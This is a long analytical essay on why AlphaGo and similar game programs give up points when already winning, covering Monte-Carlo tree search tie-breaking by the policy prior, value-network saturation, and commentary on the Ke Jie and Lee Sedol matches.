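Near the end of a won game, a player may have no risk left to remove. Suppose White leads by 6.5 points and only a few small borders are still open. One move keeps a border point, and another lets Black take it, which cuts the lead to 4.5. White wins either way, so both moves have a win probability close to 100%. In this situation, called saturation, several moves are so close to 100% (or to 0%) that the program can't rank them by win probability. AlphaGo's choice then depends mostly on the policy network's prior.

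### How the prior breaks a tie

AlphaGo's search always tries the move with the highest total of Q and the exploration bonus u. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus slightly, until another move has a higher total. After many simulations, the moves' totals are nearly equal.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use this to work out how many visits each move gets. Call the shared total U and the number of simulations N. Ignoring the 1 in the bonus's denominator:

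U = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / N(a)

Rearranging gives move a's share of the visits:

N(a)/N = (c/√N) × P(a) / (U − Q(a))

If two moves have the same Q, only the prior, P(a), differs between them on the right side of the formula. A move with three times the prior therefore gets three times the visits, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), a paper from DeepMind and Columbia University, proves that real visit counts follow this formula closely. The prior's influence shrinks as the search goes on, but only in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 times as many simulations reduce it to a tenth.

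Suppose that c is 1 and the search runs 10,000 simulations, so c/√N is 0.01. A wasteful move has a prior of 0.6, a point-saving move has a prior of 0.2, and all the other moves lose. The saving move is very slightly better, with a Q that is 0.001 higher, or 0.05 percentage points of win probability. The losing moves get only about ten visits between them, so we can leave them out. If d is U − Q for the wasteful move, the two shares have to add up to 1:

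0.01 × 0.6/d + 0.01 × 0.2/(d − 0.001) = 1

The solution is d ≈ 0.0083, which gives these visits:

| | Prior | Visits if Q is equal | Visits if the saving move's Q is 0.001 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful move | 0.6 | 7,500 | about 7,250 |
| Saving move | 0.2 | 2,500 | about 2,750 |

The program plays the wasteful move, although its search rated the other one higher. The two moves would get equal visits if the gap in Q were 2c × (0.6 − 0.2)/√N = 0.008, or 0.4 percentage points of win probability. With the gap left at 0.001, the saving move would catch up only after 640,000 simulations, or 16 million with AlphaGo Fan's setting of c = 5. AlphaGo Fan did search for longer when the most-visited move didn't have the highest Q, but the search would have had to be very long for the saving move to catch up here.

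Rollouts make such small gaps even less useful. If AlphaGo wins 99% of its rollouts after either move, luck alone typically makes the two Qs differ by about 0.002 in a search of this size, twice the gap in the example.

Programs without a policy network can also play a move that their search rates slightly lower than another. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe. After 24,465 simulations, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning. Another move's estimate was 0.02 percentage points higher, but that move had fewer visits.

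AlphaGo Fan's prior came from human games, so it should have broken many ties in favor of the move that saved points. Human games had less influence on Master's prior. According to Okun, who reported from the Ke Jie match in Wuzhen, Silver said that DeepMind had trained both of Master's networks on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo played against themselves.

Training in the style of AlphaGo Zero also does little to correct a wasteful prior, because it uses the search's visit shares as the target for the next prior. If two moves have the same Q, the search visits them in proportion to their old priors, so training leaves the ratio between those priors unchanged. A small gap in Q in favor of the saving move corrects the prior slowly. In the worked example, the wasteful move starts with 75% of the prior that the two moves share. One round of training reduces this to 72.5% and a second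 to about 70%. If the search found the same gap every time, the saving move would take the lead after about 11 rounds. This correction depends on the value network detecting the gap.

### Why the value network misses the difference

A larger lead raises the chance of winning along an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a paper about a Go program that can also play for points, use the following version:

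P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × m))

Here m is the expected lead after komi, and β measures how settled the game is. The table uses β = 2 for White. Giving Black one point of the board reduces White's lead by two points.

| White's lead | Chance of winning | Cost of giving up one point of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 68 percentage points |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 26 percentage points |
| 4.5 | 99.99% | 0.7 percentage points |
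| 6.5 | 99.9998% | 0.01 percentage points |

In the worked example, a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points wasn't enough to overcome the prior. With the same priors, the program would keep the point when it led by 4.5 and waste it when it led by 6.5. As the game becomes more settled, β rises and the curve gets steeper, so smaller leads also end up on the flat part. *SAI*, an earlier paper by Morandin, Amato and colleagues on the smaller 7 by 7 board, puts the highest useful value of β at around 10. At that value, dropping from a lead of 4.5 to 2.5 barely changes the chance of winning. At a β of just over 11, even dropping from 2.5 to 0.5 lowers it by less than 0.4 percentage points. A program like this could therefore let its lead shrink in steps and still win by half a point.

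The value network has to learn these differences from wins and losses alone. Take two positions that White wins 99.9% and 99.95% of the time, the same gap as in the worked example. The best values for v are 0.998 and 0.999. A network that gives 0.9985 for both adds only 0.00000025 to its squared error, about a millionth of the 0.234 average error that AlphaGo Fan's value network had on new positions. During training, it can reduce its error far more by improving its estimates of close positions. Telling the two positions apart with reasonable confidence would also take roughly 24,000 finished games from each.

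The flat end of the curve weakens training in another way. Even a large change inside the network barely moves its output there, so each correction to the weights is tiny. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal becomes too small for a neural network to learn from.

### Shrinking leads in AlphaGo's games

After the Ke Jie match, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and Michael Redmond began a series of video commentaries on them. He often found the winning side carelessly losing points near the end. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with about 20 moves to go, then play enough poor moves to win by only 0.5. These moves never changed who won. Redmond's theory was that the win was already certain by then, and that AlphaGo's objective was only to win, regardless of the margin.

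Under area scoring, a lead of 1.5 can't become 0.5 without an odd seki, so for those games Redmond was probably counting territory.

The shrinking leads are better evidence than the final scores. One forum member checked some of the 50 games and found that most ended with a half-point margin, but two equally strong players should produce close games anyway.

The resignations complicate Redmond's theory. AlphaGo played both sides, so when the winner's estimate was near 100%, the loser's should have been near 0%. If AlphaGo had resigned below a 20% chance of winning, as it did in the Lee Sedol match, the loser would have resigned before the winner's estimate got that high. Yet players in the same thread noticed that the loser often resigned very late, when it was only 0.5 or 1.5 points behind. Either DeepMind used a much lower threshold for these games, or AlphaGo's estimates were further from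 100% than Redmond's theory requires.

Spight checked the end of game 31 and found no lost points. The result depended on a last small ko, and each side had wasted a ko threat earlier. Black might have hoped for a mistake, but Spight couldn't see how White's move 308 could do anything except lower its chance of winning. White won the ko anyway, so the wasted threat didn't change the result.

Antti Törmänen's book *Invisible* (2017), a collection of AlphaGo's games, has further examples. Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of one game, and many of the book's games that didn't end in resignation. They attribute these moves to win probabilities so close to 100% or 0% that AlphaGo couldn't tell good moves from bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but a lost point alone doesn't show why AlphaGo gave it up.

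Their own program gives more direct evidence because it estimates the score as well as the chance of winning. When they set it to aim only for a win, it beat the strong Korean amateur Oh Chimin by 2.5 points on a 9 by 9 board. Its evaluations suggest it had been giving up points since move 20.

Hex has no points to give up, because players win by connecting opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays other games, wastes moves instead. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows positions in which AlphaZero rates every available move above 0.99 and then prolongs the game unnecessarily, even though delaying an available win can't make it safer.

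AlphaZero does the same in chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) includes a game in which White is clearly winning and has a tempting rook check, but AlphaZero chooses a slower approach because, according to the commentary, "a win is a win!"

### Telling error, safety and indifference apart

A slack move may be an error that lowers the chance of winning, or a safe move that raises it. The program may also rate several moves about equally, so that its choice among them depends on the prior or on chance.

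To tell these apart, we need a program that estimates both points and win probability, preferably one stronger than the program that played the move. It should analyze the slack move and the best point-saving alternative from the same position, with a long search for each. The first thing to check is whether the move really lost points. If it did, the win probabilities show which explanation fits:

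| Explanation | Win probability compared with the point-saving move |
|---|---|
| Error | Lower |
| Safety | Higher |
| Indifference | The same, within the accuracy of the search |

AlphaGo's own estimates can't rule out an error, because the estimates themselves may have been wrong. Errors are easier to identify in Connect Four, where perfect play is known. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a program that learned only from final results matched perfect play in 1,700 of 2,165 positions (78.5%). But it usually made its first mistake within the first few moves, and it repeatedly gave up winning positions.

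Errors are plausible in AlphaGo's endgames too. Spight pointed out that people can divide a late position into separate regions and work out each one, whereas AlphaGo searches the whole board at once. He thought AlphaGo was unlikely to lose a point at the very end, where it could work out every sequence, but wouldn't be surprised if people found it losing one or two points 80 to 100 moves earlier.

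Showing that a move gave up points requires comparing it with another move in the same position. Knotwilg (2016) studied AlphaGo's 2.5-point win over Fan Hui in *AlphaGo's endgame* and concluded that Fan had played the endgame much better. Another forum member then ran the game through an older program, Many Faces of Go. By the program's count, AlphaGo lost about 20 points between moves 160 and 210, but the program's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning rose.

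A leader's chance of winning normally rises as the game runs out, whatever the quality of each move, so this is weak evidence of safe play. The 20-point loss is also hard to believe. If AlphaGo lost that many points and still won by 2.5, Fan must have played on when he was more than 20 points behind. More likely, Many Faces had counted too much of the center as AlphaGo's territory.

Some moves that gave up points are hard to classify as either safer or merely as good as the alternative. In the game against the team of five Chinese professionals, AlphaGo gave up points to capture three stones. Diana Koszegi, a professional, found it hard to believe that bad endgame play could improve AlphaGo's chances. Uberdude replied that if AlphaGo had saved the points, some of its simulated games would have missed a necessary move later and lost a capturing race. Capturing the stones removed those losses.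 If he is right, AlphaGo did estimate a higher chance of winning after capturing, but only because its simulations included a mistake it would probably not have made in the actual game. A stronger program might rate the two moves equally.

### Was a discarded point a reserve?

On the day the Lee Sedol match ended, yamiyodare suggested on a Go forum that AlphaGo could use extra value networks trained with different komi. If several moves had a 100% win rate, it could choose the one that would do best with a less favorable komi. DrStraw asked why AlphaGo needed to win by more, since it wasn't playing for stakes.

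Spight objected that a later mistake could be larger than the remaining lead. Another member, mitsun, replied that this was surely part of the risk the program was already minimizing. Spight answered that the estimate of the risk could be wrong.

Mitsun's reply works for mistakes that turn up in the search. If some rollouts include an endgame blunder, a larger lead survives more of them, so Q is higher. The reply doesn't work for a mistake that the program makes in every simulation. Suppose that in one game in 100, AlphaGo counts a point as its own that really belongs to the opponent. Its true lead is then two points smaller than its estimate. With an estimated lead of 2.5 it still wins, but with 0.5 it loses. A slack move that reduces the estimated lead from 2.5 to 0.5 therefore turns one win in 100 into a loss, even if both positions look like certain wins. Robert Jasiek similarly argued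 in the thread that AlphaGo should keep its points in case it misread a position again, as it had in game four against Lee.

Kirby, another member, thought that a program could reduce its uncertainty instead of keeping points to cover its mistakes. This is a good defense of safe moves, but it doesn't justify giving up points when that leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Spight had noticed the difference, and wrote that many of the moves the programs made when ahead "look silly" rather than safe.

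Spight also gave an example of a move that was merely imprecise. At move 264 of the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move worth 1 point when one worth 1.25 was available. This didn't lose the game and may not have lost a point, but Spight thought the same choice could lose on a different board. He expected any strong program to choose correctly if the result depended on it, because so late in the game it could read to the end.

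When the debate resumed in 2017, lightvector tried to reconcile the two sides in yamiyodare's thread. Spight was right that programs sometimes gave up points for nothing before they had read out the rest of the game. Zen, a strong Japanese program, and others had lost games this way when they were at a high amateur level. They misjudged one part of the board but were far enough ahead to win anyway, until they gave up too many points elsewhere. But lightvector argued that slack moves lost a game only when the program had also misjudged whether it needed the points, and that correcting this misjudgment was easier than preventing slack moves and improved the program's play everywhere.

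Uberdude added that Zen still had this problem at top professional level. In a game against Park Junghwan, Zen was ahead by about the value of komi, lost part of its lead, and then misjudged some dead stones, though confusion over the scoring rules also contributed. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) likewise warns that slack moves can occasionally lose an advantage and change the result.

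Lightvector's argument is a good reason for programmers to work on a program's judgment before trying to stop it from giving up points in the endgame. But spare points are still worth something because no program's judgment is perfect, so a program should keep a point when it loses nothing by doing so.

A similar argument supports keeping chances that depend on the opponent's mistakes. In a chess position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero forced a draw. A grandmaster said that Black had other risk-free moves that gave White a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero rated all the drawing moves as equal.

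On March 18, 2016, uPWarrior proposed a rule in yamiyodare's thread that would have kept the spare points. The program would have one network for the chance of winning and another for the margin. When the two networks gave different best moves, the program would take the extra points if doing so lowered its win probability by less than a small threshold, such as 0.01%. uPWarrior suggested that the extra points might more than make up for that loss, because they protected against the program's blind spots.

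In the worked example, this rule picks the saving move, which has more points and a slightly higher win probability. The rule still picks a safe move when that move is really safer. In the earlier example, the sharp move wins 84% of the time and the safe one wins 98%, a difference of 14 percentage points, which is far above any sensible threshold.

The threshold is hard to set because luck alone can produce differences of about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 simulations and rollouts like AlphaGo Fan's. That is ten times the 0.01 in uPWarrior's example, so a threshold that low would often reject the extra points because of noise. A higher threshold would accept more real losses. Fifty moves that each lower the win probability by 0.1 percentage points could reduce it by up to 5 percentage points in a single game.

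Chess programmers have considered something similar. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, 123 (2020) asked about the endgames of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Dietrich Kappe replied that the results were good but the aesthetics weren't. He suggested, among other things, a small bonus for pleasing moves, such as pushing pawns or winning material.

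## The half-point win over Ke Jie

AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point after 289 moves. DeepMind attributed the small margin to caution. But AlphaGo may also have given up points because they couldn't change the result, or it may never have led by much.

### The game

Ke played Black. He had prepared by studying AlphaGo's recent online games, in which it often put an early stone on a 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges of a corner. Ke placed his second stone on the upper left 3-3 point, C17. On move 7 he invaded the lower right corner at R3, another 3-3 point, although White already had a stone nearby at Q4. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that viewers gasped at the invasion. The professional Xu Ying said that Go teachers would never let a child play there so early.

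The magazine places the turning point at move 54, when AlphaGo played E10. The move separated three black stones on the left side (C10, C11 and D10) from three others (E11, F11 and F12). In a press release by Google (2017), Ke says the cut shocked him because it would never happen in a game between people. When he analyzed it afterwards, he found it very good because it served at least two purposes at once.

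At move 69, after only a few minutes' thought, Ke attached a stone to White's position at L5. Uberdude thought that Ke got what he wanted, a way to settle his stones inside White's area. But Ke lost two stones that turned out to be worth more than the commentator Michael Redmond had first judged. Uberdude had the same impression of much of the game. AlphaGo let Ke have the trades he was aiming for, apparently because it rated the results as good enough to win.

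In one of those trades, AlphaGo took the upper left corner and Ke took much of the left side. At move 200 AlphaGo captured Ke's opening stone at C17, and at move 229 Ke captured the E10 stone that had shocked him, along with two others.

The players continued until no neutral points were left. AlphaGo filled one at J14, and Ke filled the last one at H16. By then Ke had 13 minutes left of his three hours, while AlphaGo had used 1 hour and 29 minutes, according to Sixth Tone, an online magazine from Shanghai.

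Replaying the moves and counting the final board gives Black 184 points and White 177, so White wins by half a point after komi. Sohu (2017), a Chinese news site, gave the margin as a quarter of a stone. This is the same result in the usual Chinese form, since Black's 184 points are 0.25 short of the 184.25 threshold.

White also wins by half a point if the game is scored by territory. Black played 145 stones and White 144, so Black's lead of 7 by area is a lead of 6 by territory, and the usual komi under territory scoring is 6.5.

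### How large the lead was

Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reports that in Redmond's analysis AlphaGo led from fairly early in the game. Garlock also quotes a tweet by Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, saying that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. Uberdude wrote that AlphaGo had been more than half a point ahead and then played a "soft/safe endgame".

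DeepZenGo, a version of the Japanese program Zen, also rated AlphaGo's position as better from the beginning. In Uberdude's thread, pookpooi relayed its estimates from a Japanese broadcast, which put AlphaGo's chance of winning above 80% in the middle game and close to 100% in the endgame.

None of these people said how many points AlphaGo was ahead, but we can estimate it roughly with the models from earlier sections. With a spread of 8 points, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to an expected lead of about 6.7 points. A much smaller lead is enough in the endgame, where a lead of 2.5 points wins more than 99% of the time on the S-shaped curve with β = 2.

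The half point could therefore be what remained of a lead of six or seven points, or of a 2.5-point lead after AlphaGo lost one point of the board. Ke may also have closed some of the gap by playing the endgame well. There is good evidence that AlphaGo was winning comfortably, but much weaker evidence that it gave up many points.

### Looking for the lost points

In its coverage of the endgame, Sohu singled out AlphaGo's move 144, which a headline described as slightly unexpected. That does not mean the move lost points. It was at B9, on the left side, and it left four black stones with only two liberties. If Ke had ignored it, AlphaGo could have captured them by playing at B11. Ke played B11 himself, and AlphaGo then played M11, near the center.

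Just before this, Ke had reduced the three white stones at D9, E9 and E10 to two liberties. AlphaGo didn't try to rescue them, and Ke captured them at move 229. That may be what surprised the commentators. But move 144 was sente, since it forced a reply and let AlphaGo choose where to play next. Abandoning weak stones isn't obviously safe play, and with about half the game still to come, it probably wasn't indifference either. AlphaGo may have judged M11 to be worth more.

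Uberdude's comment covers the endgame as a whole and doesn't name any moves. A soft move also isn't necessarily safe, because it may not remove any risk.

The timing of the lost points is better evidence of whether AlphaGo was avoiding risk or was indifferent to the margin. If it gave up points in the middle game, when its chance of winning was still somewhere above 80%, a safe move could have reduced its risk of losing substantially. If it gave them up when its chance was already close to 100%, a safe move could hardly have helped, so indifference is the more likely explanation. People who say that AlphaGo let its lead shrink mostly mean in the endgame, so indifference probably accounts for at least some of the lost points.

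This depends on Zen's estimates being about right, and Zen itself had trouble judging endgames. Pookpooi also doesn't say at which move the estimate came close to 100%, so that may have happened only after AlphaGo had given up the points. The full record of the game is public, so anyone with a suitable program could run the comparison described in the previous section on each of AlphaGo's endgame moves.

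### What Hassabis and Silver said

At the press conference after the game, a reporter offered a theory, which they called imaginative, that perhaps AlphaGo was no longer satisfied with just winning and now wanted to control the exact margin. The reporter asked whether AlphaGo had really reached that level and, if not, how long it would take. Sohu printed a transcript of the answers.

Hassabis said that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning rather than its margin, so it picks the less risky path. He described this as a tradeoff between certainty about the margin and the probability of winning.

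David Silver, who led the research, added that the team could have chosen a different goal, such as maximizing the margin, but gave AlphaGo the goal they wanted it to pursue in a match. With that goal, he said, AlphaGo may give up points to reduce a risk, "even if that risk seems to be very small."

The first part of Hassabis's answer is accurate and explains both kinds of slack move. A program that maximizes its chance of winning will give up points for safety, and it may also give up points that don't affect that chance. But the part about certainty and risk explains only the safe moves. When two moves are equally certain to win, a preference for "the more certain path" doesn't explain the choice between them.

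Silver's addition is the extreme case of the safety explanation. AlphaGo should give up points to remove even a tiny risk, provided its search can detect the difference. In the earlier worked example, a gap of 0.05 percentage points was too small to change AlphaGo's move. At that scale, AlphaGo could just as easily give up a point and take on slightly more risk.

The word "tradeoff" is also a little misleading, because AlphaGo had no estimate of the margin to weigh against its chance of winning. Its moves look like a tradeoff to someone counting points.

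Neither of them directly answered the question about controlling the margin, but AlphaGo's objective ignored the margin, so the program had no reason to aim for a particular one.

### Why half a point can be a comfortable win

A final margin describes the position after the last move, when nothing can go wrong any more. If White is half a point ahead and the only move left is for Black to fill a neutral point, White is certain to win, provided the count already allows for that point. How close AlphaGo came to losing depends on what happened earlier. If Ke's chance of winning never rose above 20%, the game was fairly one-sided despite the half-point margin. It was close if his chance reached 45%, and would have been even if he had later collapsed and lost by 30 points.

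Ke probably came closest to winning in game two, although he resigned after 155 moves, which looks like a more decisive loss than half a point. In a second press release from Google (2017), Silver says that when the team checked AlphaGo's evaluation, it rated the game as perfectly balanced. If anything, it had Ke slightly ahead after the opening, and it predicted a win for AlphaGo only towards the end. Zen's estimate of Ke's chances went as high as 60%.

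AlphaGo's own win probabilities would be the best evidence of how close the first game was, but DeepMind seems not to have published them. It had published win probabilities for the match against Lee Sedol, and Fan's commentary on that match gives figures for particular moves, such as 56% after move 26 of one game. For game two against Ke, DeepMind described the estimates in words, and Google's press release on game one doesn't mention them.

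In *AlphaGo's next move*, published on the last day of the summit, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced a tool that would show AlphaGo's analysis of positions. They also said Ke would work with them on a study of the match, in which they hoped to share some of that analysis.

### The other games that went to a count

The only other game decided by counting the score in AlphaGo's three formal matches was the first against Fan Hui in 2015. The *Nature* paper and the game archive *AlphaGo* both give the margin as 2.5 points, but Manning, who refereed the match, wrote that AlphaGo won by 1.5.

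Both figures can be right. The game lasted 272 moves, so each player placed 136 stones and Black's lead on the board is the same under area and territory scoring. If White won by 2.5 with a komi of 7.5, Black led by 5 on the board. With a komi of 6.5, which is usual for territory scoring, White wins by 1.5. Manning doesn't explain his figure, but he was probably counting territory, since White almost never wins by 1.5 under area scoring.

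This game seems to have been more of a real contest than the one against Ke, and that probably explains its small margin. In Manning's account, AlphaGo let Fan connect an invading group to safety and got a wall in return that did little. Fan then relaxed a little, AlphaGo made a large endgame gain in a corner and kept the initiative, and a tight endgame decided the result. The AlphaGo that played Fan was also a far weaker program.

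Master's 60 online games provide a larger sample. Fourteen of them went to a count, with these margins:

| AlphaGo's winning margin | Number of games |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 1 |

Eight of the fourteen games ended with a margin between 2 and 6 points, and only two with a margin of half a point. If AlphaGo had tried to win by the smallest possible margin, and had been able to steer its games that way, more of them should have ended by half a point. The largest margin came against Nie Weiping, a star of the 1980s. One of the wins by 5.5 points was against Ke, five months before the match in Wuzhen. The difference between that result and the half-point win in Wuzhen doesn't show that Ke had become five points stronger.

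The sample is also skewed towards close games, since 45 of the other 46 online games ended in resignation and one on time. VentureBeat pointed out that resignations also hid AlphaGo's winning margins in the match against Lee Sedol. All the other games at the Wuzhen summit ended in resignation, and the archive lists all 50 self-play games that DeepMind released afterwards as resignations.

### How the press described the result

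Many headlines presented the game as close. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world's top human Go player* (2017) is typical, although the article says AlphaGo had a significant lead for most of the game. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* also calls the win narrow but attributes the margin to a safer strategy. TechNode's *The only surprise at today's AlphaGo match was by how little Ke Jie lost* (2017) presents the small margin as the news, because everyone had expected AlphaGo to win.

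Hassabis encouraged this reading. At the press conference where he explained that AlphaGo ignores the margin, he also called the game "so close" and thanked Ke for pushing AlphaGo to its limits. He may have been thinking of the middle game, or just being polite to a player who had lost.

Some reports repeated DeepMind's explanation but changed its meaning. New Atlas' *Google's AI beats world's top-ranking Go player* says that AlphaGo sometimes gives up points strategically to help it later. That makes it sound as if a slack move gains points later in the game. A safe move only makes the win more certain, and an indifferent move has no benefit. Salman's *Google's AI AlphaGo Beats Ke Jie, The Number One Go Player* wrongly says that Ke resigned.

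Contrary to the headlines, *The World of Chinese* concluded that Ke had never had a chance, explaining that AlphaGo looks for the surest win, not the largest. A guest Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives* went further, saying that Ke couldn't have won any of the three games.

Go players were still arguing about the half point that October, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. A forum member called tartaric, who had confused Zero with the version that played in Wuzhen, thought Zero couldn't be that strong because Ke had matched it in the first game. Uberdude replied in *AlphaGo Zero* that Ke "got stomped" and that the half-point score was a gift from AlphaGo. Zen's estimates support Uberdude's view that AlphaGo was winning, but they don't show how many points it gave away.

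## How professionals read these moves in the match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, most commentators judged AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol as they would a person's. A professional who loses points when the better move is easy to find has misread something, is short of time, or isn't as strong as people thought. This rule works well for professionals, who play endgames so accurately that a lost point is nearly always a mistake.

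Before the match, Lee studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and saw inaccurate and even timid moves, according to *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account by the online Go school Go Magic. He wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Stronger programs have since confirmed that some of those moves were poor, and in parts of the middle game they prefer Fan's play to AlphaGo's. So Lee read the moves fairly well, but DeepMind had spent the five months since those games training a stronger version, which nobody outside the company had seen play.

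### Game one: a slack move and a comeback

AlphaGo played White in the first game. Its move 80, which An Younggil called slack, was at G13, directly below its own stone at G14. Two isolated black stones stood nearby at H14 and J14, which fits Kierulf's guess that AlphaGo was removing aji. But move 80 also gave Lee two moves in a row in the lower left corner. He had just approached AlphaGo's single stone there with F3, and when AlphaGo didn't answer, he played C6.

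David Ormerod, who wrote about the match with An for the website Go Game Guru, thought Lee's comeback started with that second move. Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, took a similar view in his lecture slides *Mastering the Game of Go*, from the day before game five. He wrote that AlphaGo made a mistake in the lower left and that Lee was then leading. Both thought Lee later threw the game away, and Ormerod named move 129 as the losing move.

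DeepMind's staff judged the game differently because they could see AlphaGo's estimates. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* is by a reporter who watched the game with Hassabis and Silver. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, and their smiles made it clear that they expected to win. The public commentators were still unsure at that point. Lee resigned about half an hour later.

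Later analysis supports AlphaGo's estimates. Go Magic reports that modern programs rate the game as comfortable for White from very early on, with the advantage growing after the first fight. If so, Lee probably never led in the lower left. An may still have been right that move 80 was slack, even if others were wrong about who was winning, because a player with a comfortable lead can waste a few points without losing it.

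At least one professional took lost points as a sign that AlphaGo was winning. A viewer of Myungwan Kim's commentary for the American Go Association recalled that, during one of the first two games, Kim became fairly sure AlphaGo was winning once the fighting in the lower right had ended. Kim guessed that AlphaGo had given up about 1.5 points there because it was going to win anyway.

### Game two: the shoulder hit and move 167

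AlphaGo played Black in the second game, and its move 37 became the most famous of the match. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this closer to the edge, because a shoulder hit on the fifth line seems to give the opponent too much territory.

In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Shenoute passed on a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. They reportedly rated it at the level of a fourth- or fifth-dan professional, well below the top rank of ninth dan. Shenoute thought the move might have been the shoulder hit. Another member, mumps, replied that Gu might have to reconsider.

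Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had looked up this move's prior probability and found it was about one in ten thousand. With a prior that low, a move can collect the most visits only if the search rates it higher than the likelier moves, so the prior didn't simply break a tie in its favor. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later and much stronger program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

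The argument about lost points mostly concerned the endgame. At move 166 Lee played O19, which threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top. AlphaGo played L11 in the center instead of defending, and Lee soon broke in at O17. Ignoring the threat looked to some commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, saw no mistake in move 167. The move looked slack because it left a threat unanswered, but AlphaGo had secured points in the center instead, and a point is worth the same anywhere on the board. If the two areas were worth about the same, the move lost little or nothing.

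An also changed his view of such moves within the same week. He had treated move 80 as an ordinary weak move, but later suggested that when AlphaGo plays a slack-looking move, "perhaps it should more accurately be viewed as a declaration of victory".

According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), Lee was more than 10 points behind when he resigned. AlphaGo was therefore far enough ahead to win despite any points it lost with move 167, unless Lee fell most of that distance behind after that move.

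Professionals also disagreed about where Lee had gone wrong. In An's view, control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when a few slack moves by Lee let AlphaGo get ahead "almost before you notice it". Yoo Changhyuk, quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed mistakes Lee made in overtime. When Shenoute tuned in around move 150, Kim was saying Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps not starting a ko at the top. Lee said he had never felt ahead.

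Hassabis told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from the midway point. In the British Go Association's record of the press conference, he says his team weren't that confident towards the end because the professional commentators kept changing their minds, even though AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was still rising.

It was hard to know whose assessment of the game to believe. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, pointed out in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo reportedly had a steady advantage in the last part of the game. No other program in March 2016 was strong enough to check the human opinions, and Regan asked who besides AlphaGo could do it.

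### Game three: when everyone could see the lead

In the third game, professionals had much less trouble interpreting AlphaGo's quieter moves. An suggested that Lee might have lost the game as early as move 31. Müller's slides describe AlphaGo as relaxing after the first big fight while keeping a safe lead. At move 148, AlphaGo left a complicated ko to play at J18, which An and Ormerod took as a sign of confidence.

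Leaving Lee's approach move unanswered had looked like a weakness in game one, but leaving a ko now looked like strength, largely because the commentators had already decided that AlphaGo was winning.

Lee also prepared differently after game two, reportedly staying up all night with several other professionals to plan how to play. They had noticed that AlphaGo tended to simplify the board when it was ahead, so Lee tried to complicate it in game three, but he still lost. The professionals were treating the simple moves as a sign of how the program worked and a possible way to beat it, which was much more useful than treating them as blunders.

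### Consolidation and boards that look even

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who had played only about ten games of Go, tried to use the way AlphaGo's search works to explain the points it lost in game two. He considered two possibilities. Either the search had failed to detect that a move lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, or it had found that the move raised that chance despite losing points, for example by forcing a sequence that left less uncertainty. He called the second possibility "consolidation".

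He advised suspecting that odd moves are consolidation whenever the program goes on to win, especially if they come in the endgame, where this kind of search is strongest. He thought the late moves in game two suggested that AlphaGo might win all five games.

Consolidation was a better guess than AlphaGo suddenly forgetting how to play endgames. But it leaves out the possibility that AlphaGo was indifferent to the size of its lead, and so assumes that AlphaGo got something in return for every point it gave up. Winning afterwards isn't strong evidence for consolidation either, because a stronger player usually wins even after a few real mistakes.

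Irpan also argued that people want a bigger lead because their predictions are imprecise, whereas a program has an exact measure of its own uncertainty. Game four, three days later, showed that this measure could be very wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, extended the argument from single moves to whole games. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he suspected that Lee's chance of winning had been falling slowly from early on. After each of Lee's small mistakes, he thought, the board still looked even to people because they were looking at territory. Professionals who thought the game had turned late might have failed to see who was already winning. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years. For game one, modern analysis seems to support him.

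He also made the stronger claim that people couldn't identify AlphaGo's mistakes at all. If you think X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, you should conclude that you have misjudged X or Y. He compared this to the stock market, where someone who thinks they see an exploitable pattern in prices is probably mistaken.

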